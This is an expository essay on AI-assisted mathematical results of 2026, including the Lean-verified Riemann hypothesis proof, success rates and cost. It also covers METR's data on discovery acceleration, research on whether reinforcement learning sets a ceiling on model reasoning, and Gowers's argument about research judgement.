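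Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for certifying the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the problem. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

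Understanding the proof takes much longer. Quanta Magazine quotes an expert who said that Alpöge's four-page announcement "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. On the first day, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's three AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them and put the Riemann proof last. His initial impression was that it draws on the full power of the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

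Naskręcki has since mapped the argument in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It has one very hard step and two familiar ones, and the hard step concerns sums over primes such as

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise. The terms after the sum subtract its expected size, so G(y) measures how far the primes deviate from their expected pattern. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of ln 2π. At y = 10,000, that bound is less than 5, while the sum is about 76,000.

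The hard step proves that certain combinations of these sums have an upper bound only slightly larger than √x throughout ranges of arbitrarily large x. It doesn't need a matching lower bound. The proof gets the upper bound from chains of about √x theta lifts, each of which carries a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain.

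The next step rules out zeros to the right of the centre line, because they would break the ceiling. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would add waves of size roughly x^0.6 to the sums, and these would eventually rise above a ceiling of x^0.55. The last step rules out zeros to the left, because the symmetry of the zeta function would give each one a mirror image on the right. Lean has checked that these two steps work if the ceiling holds, so a mathematician can study them without reading the rest.

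*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function, which Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from a ceiling of this kind and reduces the ceiling to thirteen further claims in classical language, but proves none of them outright. The hardest part was therefore still available only in Lean in the version of 22 November.

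Three days later a team at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. At 50 lines to a page it would fill about 1,500 pages, which specialists could plausibly study, although Lean code is much harder to read than prose. Rubinstein checked the short version too, and it passed. Most of the original 17 million lines were evidently unnecessary, so the length of the first version is a poor measure of how many new ideas the proof contains.

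By December, mathematicians were lecturing on the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it.

It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the model. Quanta Magazine judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge had spent months working with Claude and wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari (blogging as Persiflage, 2026) compares the discovery to finding a book in a library that contains every possible book. When a reader objected that this makes Alpöge sound passive, Calegari agreed and said he does not know how to judge the achievement.

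Tao had expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The early descriptions fit a new connection better, but they come from people who have had only two weeks to study the argument.

### How many problems the models failed to solve

The October release is the best source for a success rate because OpenAI said how many problems it had tried, about 4,000. It published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

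| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Even the lowest figure is remarkable for open research problems, though it also means the model made no publishable progress on more than nine in ten of them.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. Such an error can invalidate a long proof, because many arguments depend on showing that one quantity is larger than another, and a wrong sign can make a supporting term count against that conclusion. The withdrawals lower the success rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%, if each concerned a different problem. But by 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Readers had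 had little time to check the rest, so more errors probably remain in the proofs without Lean code.

Lean code doesn't settle everything here either. In mid-November, Torres reports, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the standard tests that check whether the code proves what it should on many of the October results. Torres also summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written one. The Lean theorem stands, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

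The choice of problems affects these rates at least as much as errors do. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) reports a rumour that the company tried about 500 problems to get the ten results of August, which would be a success rate of 2%. A model that solved 45% of one kind of problem and 2% of another would score 9.3% on a list with 17% of the first kind and 83% of the second. A shift in the mix of tasks that users request has the same effect.

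A problem's fame is also a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model. The October results apparently include proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems ranked as most important. That is a success rate of at least 18%, about twice the overall rate. The quasi-Riemann result shouldn't count towards any such rate, because OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure.

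Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result takes $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, including them brings the cost of each full solution to between $1,700 and $17,000. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but it excludes the time people need to check the results.

### Whether discovery has sped up

In August METR published *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which looks for changes in the overall pace of discovery instead of judging individual results. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR audited their work. The clearest change was in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit.

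| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Credited at least partly to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

Serious flaws increased less than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more flaws than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had used. Attackers can start using a flaw long after it is disclosed, so that gap may narrow.

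METR found some acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this count doesn't measure their quality. AI had helped solve three problems on existing lists of famous open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture and half of a problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Mathematicians had been solving problems on Green's list at a steady rate of just under two a year.

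METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient programs. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and none of the gains was credited to AI. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, became only 0.6% faster in its 2025 release, after gains of 9% to 13% in the previous three releases. An AI system did set a record for training a small image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

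METR suggested four possible reasons for these differences. People may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws. Some fields may be harder for models, AI companies may keep their best optimisations secret, and the data may be worse in some fields than in others.

Secrecy is a plausible explanation for methods of training AI models, but it can't easily explain Stockfish, an open project whose improvements have little commercial value to an AI company. Low spending explains that case better. Some of the series may also have little room left for improvement. The lowest known exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, has fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can time a program as easily as it can test for a security flaw.

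METR's verdict on mathematics looked cautious after the autumn. In August, METR had counted one solution in 26 years to the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. AI systems then produced proofs for the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Between the two, OpenAI's models proved half of a third problem, on the mathematics of quantum fields, and a committee of outside experts accepted the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is also on two of METR's other lists, those of David Hilbert and Stephen Smale, so its proof changes three of METR's counts. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize, because it wrote the rules before such proofs were possible.

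The number of recorded vulnerabilities continued to rise in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, of which attackers still exploit about 1.4%.

Optimisation has changed more in theory than in practice. In November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, can be computed in about n√(log n) operations, whereas the standard method takes n log n. Such results apply to very large inputs and may never make a real program faster, so METR's series could stay flat even while the theory advances quickly.

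### What survives of the 2025 claim

Taken literally, the claim that models have produced no new result is false. They have met Wyeth's test by proving open conjectures that nobody constructed for the purpose, and many results are candidates for Patel's "single new discovery."

Until November, a sceptic could reply that AI companies try thousands of problems and announce the ones that happen to suit a model. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis greatly weakens this reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as pointing out that people had named this problem in advance, for decades, as a sign of very capable AI. One week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that a dinner companion asked him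 the night before whether a proof would take several more years.

The objection still applies to success rates and partly to the Riemann proof. Other problems that people named in advance, such as P versus NP, remain open, and the Riemann proof had an expert guide. But an expert isn't always necessary. METR quotes Anthropic's account of earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Lamzouri's talk *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* covered a Claude result that came before the full proof and placed that share of the zeros on the critical line.

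The argument continues over Wyeth's broader standard, "conceptual knowledge production". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet. The definition seems too strict, since Yates (2026) observes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians can now rely on the hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". But De Toffoli and Duede's complaint about understanding doesn't depend on their definition. Calegari, who welcomed the proof, also tells his students that understanding is the goal.

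A narrower version of the 2025 claim is therefore still open to argument. The narrower claim is that models solve problems people have posed, mostly with tools people have made, and have not yet supplied a concept or question that changes how people think about a subject. Nothing from 2026 clearly refutes this. The strongest possible counterexamples are the sieve in the quasi-Riemann paper, which at least one later paper builds on, and the long chains of theta lifts, which have so far solved one problem.

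## Testing the claim that training sets a fixed ceiling

If models have not yet supplied a new concept, better training may change that, or no amount of training may be enough. The usual argument for a permanent limit has four steps:

1. A language model learns from text that people have written.
2. It can therefore only recombine what that text contains.
3. Reinforcement learning makes its existing abilities more reliable and adds none.
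4. New ideas therefore stay out of its reach, however much training it gets.

The 2026 theorems rule out a low ceiling, but someone who sees a proof as a recombination of known mathematics can still accept all four steps.

### Learning from text and recombining it

Models learn from human text at first, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) they also learn from an automatic check on their own attempts. Running a model's attempts at a program can reveal one that works, even if nobody has ever written a program for that task.

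The word "recombine" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, every sentence recombines known words and every Lean proof recombines known rules. Models and mathematicians are both limited to this kind of recombination, yet both can reach new theorems. In the strong sense, recombining means joining only ideas that somebody has already written down whole. Being restricted to that would be a real limit on models, but it doesn't follow from the way they learn, so the claim needs separate evidence.

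Even combining whole ideas might never stop producing new ones. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern notes that every useful combination becomes material for further ones. If a collection holds 1,000 ideas, each new idea can pair with 1,000 old ones. If one pair in 500 is useful, each new idea leads to two more on average, and the collection keeps growing. If only one in 10,000 is useful, each new idea leads to an average of 0.1 more, and growth soon stops. The argument for a ceiling depends on something like the second case but doesn't show that it holds.

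The claim about reinforcement learning is easier to test, because researchers can compare a model before and after the training.

### The pass@k experiment

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the best-known comparison of this kind. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

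pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. The score on a test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves the problems, and pass@k for a large k measures how many it can solve at all.

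Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a test has ten problems, and training makes a model much better at eight of them but almost eliminates its rare successes on the other two:

| | Success per attempt, eight problems | Success per attempt, two problems | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 17% | 99.9% |
| After training | 60% | 0.1% | 48% | 82% |

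With one attempt per problem, the trained model is nearly three times as good. With a hundred, the untrained one solves more.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through RLVR, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. For mathematics, the starting point was a base model, one that had only learned to predict text. The trained models led at small k, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems it had not seen:

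| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in reliability and reduced coverage only slightly. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a math contest, at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

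Another of their results counts against a fixed ceiling. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This method, called distillation, raised the score at every k they tried. A model of the same size therefore passed the limit they had found, so that limit comes from a particular training method. The distilled model passed it by imitating more text, which is what causes the ceiling according to the argument's first two steps.

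### Lucky guesses and longer training

Pass@k counts a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems by hand. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six.

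Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, scored the reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 contests. It showed no gain on Minerva, a test with many physics problems, possibly because its training had covered only mathematics. The judge had only 8 billion parameters, and if it favoured the tidier style of trained models, that could account for part of the gap. To reduce errors, they ran the judge several times on each solution and compared strict and lenient ways of combining its verdicts.

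They also explain how rewarding only correct final answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%, sound reasoning earns the reward four and a half times as often. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though it sometimes rewards flawed reasoning.

Another reply came from the developers of ProRL, a method for much longer reinforcement learning, who suggested that earlier models had trained on too few subjects and for too few steps to explore. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two ProRL models with 1.5 billion parameters, giving each at least 1,024 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance can produce both gains and losses on borderline questions, so it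 can't easily explain why the losses were more than three times as large as the gains. Four of the researchers had worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, ProRL was right 96% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had reached only 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead however many attempts Wu and colleagues allowed. Longer training therefore added some abilities, but the model lost more than it gained.

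### When reliability becomes a new ability

On long tasks, making an existing ability more reliable can amount to adding a new one, though the argument treats these as different things. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 400 attempts. If training raises that rate to 70%, the model succeeds about once in six.

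For a task with ten steps, training raises the chance of success from about one in 170,000 to about one in 35. In 256 attempts, the trained model would almost certainly succeed at least once and the untrained model almost certainly would not, even though training taught it no new kind of step.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar systems of algebra, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on the longer problems followed the product of the single-step accuracies fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

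Practising skills separately isn't always enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills almost always failed when a problem needed both. Training on combined problems works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of joined problems and were then tested on chains of three. A 30-billion-parameter model got 78% of these right, compared with 58% after ordinary training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle could also solve larger versions, including some whose solutions had a structure absent from their training.

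These results show that the third step is false as a general claim. They don't show what happens when a problem needs a step the model never takes. *OMEGA* tested this too, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, offer the cleanest evidence for a limit of this kind. They invented an arithmetic with relabelled numbers and taught copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then brought the model that knew both methods above 95%, because it learned which method suited which problem. The models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and none of them invented the other. The model was small and had at most 1,000 steps of training, but the missing method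 was an ordinary one.

### Problems a model never solves

A limitation of the usual training procedure helps explain this. The procedure compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem, so when every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems just beyond its reach.

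To get around this, they added worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they gave a model solutions to 20 problems at or just past the edge of what it could solve, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports a similar result on 98 problems that a model had never solved. Training based on outlines of stronger models' solutions raised its accuracy on them to 47%.

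The strongest model has no stronger teacher, so a method that doesn't need one matters more here. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256. Most ordinary training is more practice on problems like this. It can't raise pass@256 on them, but it does make the model's solutions more alike, which can make it lose rare successes on other problems.

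The researchers tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but a larger number of problems that the model could previously solve became unsolvable. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose above the base model's on both tests. This method penalises failed attempts even when none succeed, which makes the model more likely to try a different approach.

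The gains were small. The team's final method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, and raised it by less than half a point on three larger tests. Its main achievement was improving reliability without the usual loss of coverage.

One of the newest papers, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), argues the other side, concluding that RLVR does not change how a model thinks. Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic mistakes in the working of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that signs of the mistakes in its internal activity were equally clear at all 13 stages of training they examined. This conclusion is too strong, because a model can become better at solving problems without becoming better at detecting one type of error. Coverage did rise over the same period, but only by about three problems out of 128.

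### What small models can show about large ones

All these experiments used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, often with only a few thousand training problems. Wen and colleagues say most such studies stop at 32 billion because of the cost. The strongest models of 2026 probably differ from the models tested in size, in the amount and variety of training, and in how much they have practiced using tools over many steps. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods, and named larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit.

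Some of the findings should apply to models of any size, because neither the arithmetic of long problems nor the lack of a signal when every attempt fails depends on the number of parameters. The amount of coverage lost is less likely to be the same at other sizes. In Wu and colleagues' tests, two 14-billion-parameter models each lost 23 questions, while one gained 8 and the other 16. That loss is much smaller than ProRL's, but the models' developers also used different methods, so size may not be the reason.

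A larger base model will also have rare successes on harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reinforce. Even if RLVR never took a model beyond its base, the limit would rise with each new base model. Developers can add a trained model's best solutions to its successor's training data. The pass@k results are therefore better evidence for a moving limit than for a fixed ceiling.

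### Learning from people or from the world

In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) accepts part of the ceiling argument, but only for some models. He argues that when human judgement decides what counts as a good answer, a model can reach the limits of human expertise but will rarely pass them. He calls these models knowledge-sharing. Knowledge-creating models, he argues, train against a source of truth outside human opinion, such as whether a program runs faster, and can go beyond what anyone knows. He places the two types on a continuum.

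Knowledge-sharing and knowledge-creating models should respond differently to extra computing. One query to a knowledge-sharing model gives roughly what an expert would say, and a thousand more add little. With a knowledge-creating model, it can be worth using billions of tokens on a single problem. Cunningham cites TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training a model while it works on a problem. The system set records on most of the problems its developers tried, including one of Erdős's, and wrote code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as earlier versions.

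In fields without an automatic check, such as history or the search for a "good" formula, his argument implies that models will level off near the best human experts. Even at that level, a model that matched the best specialist on every topic would have broader knowledge than any one person, and it might find connections between fields that no specialist would.

The prediction is weaker for fields where a check exists but is slow. A model could learn when a biologist's idea fails in the laboratory, but only as fast as the experiments run. Cunningham thinks the delay matters less if a field has a simple underlying structure, because a model can get further by reasoning about the data it has. Fields can also gain a check, as mathematical proof did with Lean.

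Skills learned on checkable problems might carry over to other work, which would also weaken the prediction. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) finds that they sometimes do, but it also constructs a case in which a model learned a correct strategy and then stopped using it when the problems changed. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes that models learn to reason from demonstrations instead of relying on a check. If people supply the demonstrations, Cunningham's limit may apply again.

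Users can test his prediction on their own open-ended work. They could give a model the same question twice, the second time with a hundred times the budget, and have experts compare the answers without knowing which is which. If the larger budget greatly improved proofs but made no difference on questions of taste, he would probably be right. The improvement in Willison's strategy game is a small piece of evidence against his prediction.

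### Whether something else is missing

Some people attribute the limit instead to abilities that humans have and models lack. *LLM Daydreaming* names two. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from its own work. Gwern compares this to the kind of amnesia that prevents new memories from forming, and knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea. Models also think only when somebody gives them a task, whereas people often have their best ideas while their minds wander.

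The essay proposes a way to supply the second ability. A program runs continuously in the background, picking two stored facts at random and prompting a model to find a connection between them that isn't obvious. Another model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program stores the good results with the original facts so that later rounds can build on them.

Nearly all pairs of facts would produce nothing useful. Ten thousand facts make about 50 million pairs, so at one cent a pair, a single pass would cost half a million dollars. Gwern guesses that background thought could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, more than most users would pay for an occasional insight. Developers might pay the cost themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

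The essay was written to explain why models had made no breakthrough, which is no longer true after the results of 2026. A narrower version of the idea still fits the evidence. People chose the problems that models solved, and a model that only responds to requests has little occasion to come up with its own questions.

The proposal also depends on the scoring model recognising good ideas, and models are known to do this poorly. Producing more ideas has helped little so far, partly because models repeat themselves. But random pairs of facts might produce more variety than repeated requests on one topic.

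To test whether a lack of background thought limits models, researchers could give two copies of a model the same budget. One would use it to explore random pairs of ideas, and the other to answer direct requests for new research questions. If experts who didn't know the source rated the two sets equally good, the lack of daydreaming would be a poor explanation for the limit. The same design could test learning after deployment by comparing a copy that updates its parameters as it works with one that can only keep written notes. A new concept from a model with fixed parameters and no background process would be evidence against both explanations. If either addition did help, developers could build it in, and the limit would again move.

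## Testing the claim that models search well but judge poorly

A model that came up with its own questions would still have to decide which were worth pursuing. Research judgement is the ability to tell which approaches are promising and which to drop before finishing them. In August 2026 Timothy Gowers argued that people may keep an advantage in this skill for a while, even as models overtake them in others.

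Gowers had been revising his opinion of models upwards. In May, his *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) reported that the model had produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. His August argument is more careful than *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay from the same month that called models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

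### From counterexamples to judgement

Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, starts by observing that almost all the famous problems models had solved, such as the Jacobian conjecture and the question of whether non-sofic groups exist, were settled by finding an example or a counterexample. Models had also proved general theorems, but mostly less important ones.

Gowers rejects the possible explanation that models are especially good at statements of the form "there exists an object such that", because theorems and examples can have the same logical form. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that, for every odd number n above N, there exist three primes that add up to n. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that there is a positive constant c such that, for every dimension n, there exist two ways of measuring length that differ by at least cn, on a scale where the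 largest possible difference is n. Both statements have the form "there is a number such that, for every n, there exist", but mathematicians call the first a theorem and the second an example. Vinogradov's difficulty was making the primes add up to a given n, while Gluskin's was finding two very strange objects, whose dimension took no effort to get right.

Proofs of general theorems also contain many existence problems. To show that every object with property P has property Q, a mathematician may need to find a property R that follows from P and implies Q. If models were especially good at existence problems, that would help them just as much with these proofs.

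Gowers therefore focuses on two strengths he thinks models clearly have: extensive knowledge of mathematics and the speed to make many failed attempts before one succeeds. Both suit problems that can be solved with a long series of fairly ordinary ideas. He finds some support in experts' reactions to the results. They are often amazed at first, then decide that the approach was not all that novel and that the right expert could have found it with a small hint.

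Earlier reports describe the same pattern. In May Castelvecchi wrote that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Quanta Magazine describes a test of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, on 67 mathematics problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who ran the test, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but that no single expert could have done so in all those areas.

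Some ways of looking for an example need little judgement. A model can go through a stock of standard examples, or choose an object at random and prove that it probably works, as Gluskin did. Successive approximation is harder. The model makes a guess, works out why it failed and uses the reason to make a better guess. This only helps if the model can tell whether a failed guess is close to working or not worth pursuing.

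The advantage of judgement grows with the number of steps. Suppose each step towards a proof offers ten plausible moves, and only one leads to the answer. Suppose also that a mathematician can dismiss eight of them at a glance, while a model can't dismiss any but works a million times faster. On a six-step problem, the model has a million routes to try and the mathematician has 64, so the model finishes in the time the mathematician takes to try one. On a 12-step problem, the model has a trillion routes and the mathematician has 4,096. Trying them all takes the model as long as the mathematician would take to try a million, so the mathematician finishes first.

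The mathematician becomes faster when the number of steps exceeds

d = ln(S) / ln(b_M / b_H)

Here S is the model's speed advantage, and b_M and b_H are the numbers of moves the model and the human have to follow at each step. In the example, d is about 8.6. Making the model another thousand times faster raises d to about 13, while teaching it to dismiss half the moves raises d to about 15. A modest improvement in judgement therefore raises d more here than a much larger improvement in speed.

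### Reductions that lead nowhere

Gowers calls this ability a "nose" for progress, and his impression in August was that ChatGPT did not yet have it to the same extent as people. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that seemed promising until he thought about them carefully. Its replies also often ended with a claim to have reduced the unsolved problem to a narrower and more precise question. He writes that this sounds like progress "until it has happened five times" with nothing to show for it.

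A reduction can be correct but useless. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A model could "reduce" this to showing that every whole number above 1 is either prime or exactly halfway between two primes. Two primes at equal distances on either side of n add up to 2n, so the new question is the same as the original, even though it looks narrower.

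A user can catch such cases by asking the model to derive the old and new questions from each other. If both derivations take one line, the problem has probably not become easier. A restatement can still help if it brings in better tools. The Riemann proof, for instance, replaces a question about zeros with one about sums over primes.

Gowers gives two reasons models might be slow to acquire this judgement. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts, so the training data contains few examples of people dropping a bad idea. And a model that can search widely has less need to choose carefully.

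The first reason is weaker than it looks, since reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own failed attempts. The second applies well to ordinary RLVR, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model hit one dead end or fifty first. Gowers suggests penalising models during training for exploring too many dead ends.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo suggests that training can supply judgement. Yates thinks the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", the surprising move AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's developers had trained a network on the results of finished games to estimate who would win from a given position, and the program used these estimates to decide which moves to examine instead of searching every continuation. This kind of training is much harder to apply to research, because a research problem may take years, while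 a game of Go ends within hours and always has a result.

Gowers thinks models could learn to judge ideas well within a year or two simply from continued training. He also admits that his claim that they judge poorly now is hard to test, because an idea that seems to come from deep thought may have come from a paper in the model's training data. He suggests testing weaker models whose training data leaves out some of the mathematical literature.

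### Theorems since August

The pattern Gowers noticed did not last long. Four of the main results of October and November are general theorems: the local smoothing conjecture, the quasi-Riemann result, the Riemann hypothesis, and VP ≠ VNP, which rules out every fast method of a certain kind.

Examples have continued to appear. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm can solve a standard type of logic puzzle much faster than brute force. A disproof has to show that faster algorithms exist, so Gowers would probably class it as an example. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced, and that only AI models had compared Anthropic's Lean proof with its paper.

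General theorems were already within reach in August, when Anthropic announced a result by Claude that raised the share of zeta zeros proven to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to supply one.

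But Gowers never thought that examples were special in themselves, so his explanation could still hold even if the pattern doesn't. The Riemann proof uses a great deal of existing number theory, as one would expect from a system with wide knowledge. Alpöge also supplied some of the judgement by steering the work towards combining two ideas that he and Claude had found in a simpler setting.

VP ≠ VNP is a better test of a model's own judgement. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that an internal version of Claude produced the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques, which makes a lucky combination of ordinary ideas an unlikely explanation. Anthropic and a second AI company released their proofs about four hours apart, and the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.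 Two models would be unlikely to find rare routes to the same theorem on the same day by luck alone. But the companies may have chosen the problem, or when to publish, because they knew what the other was doing.

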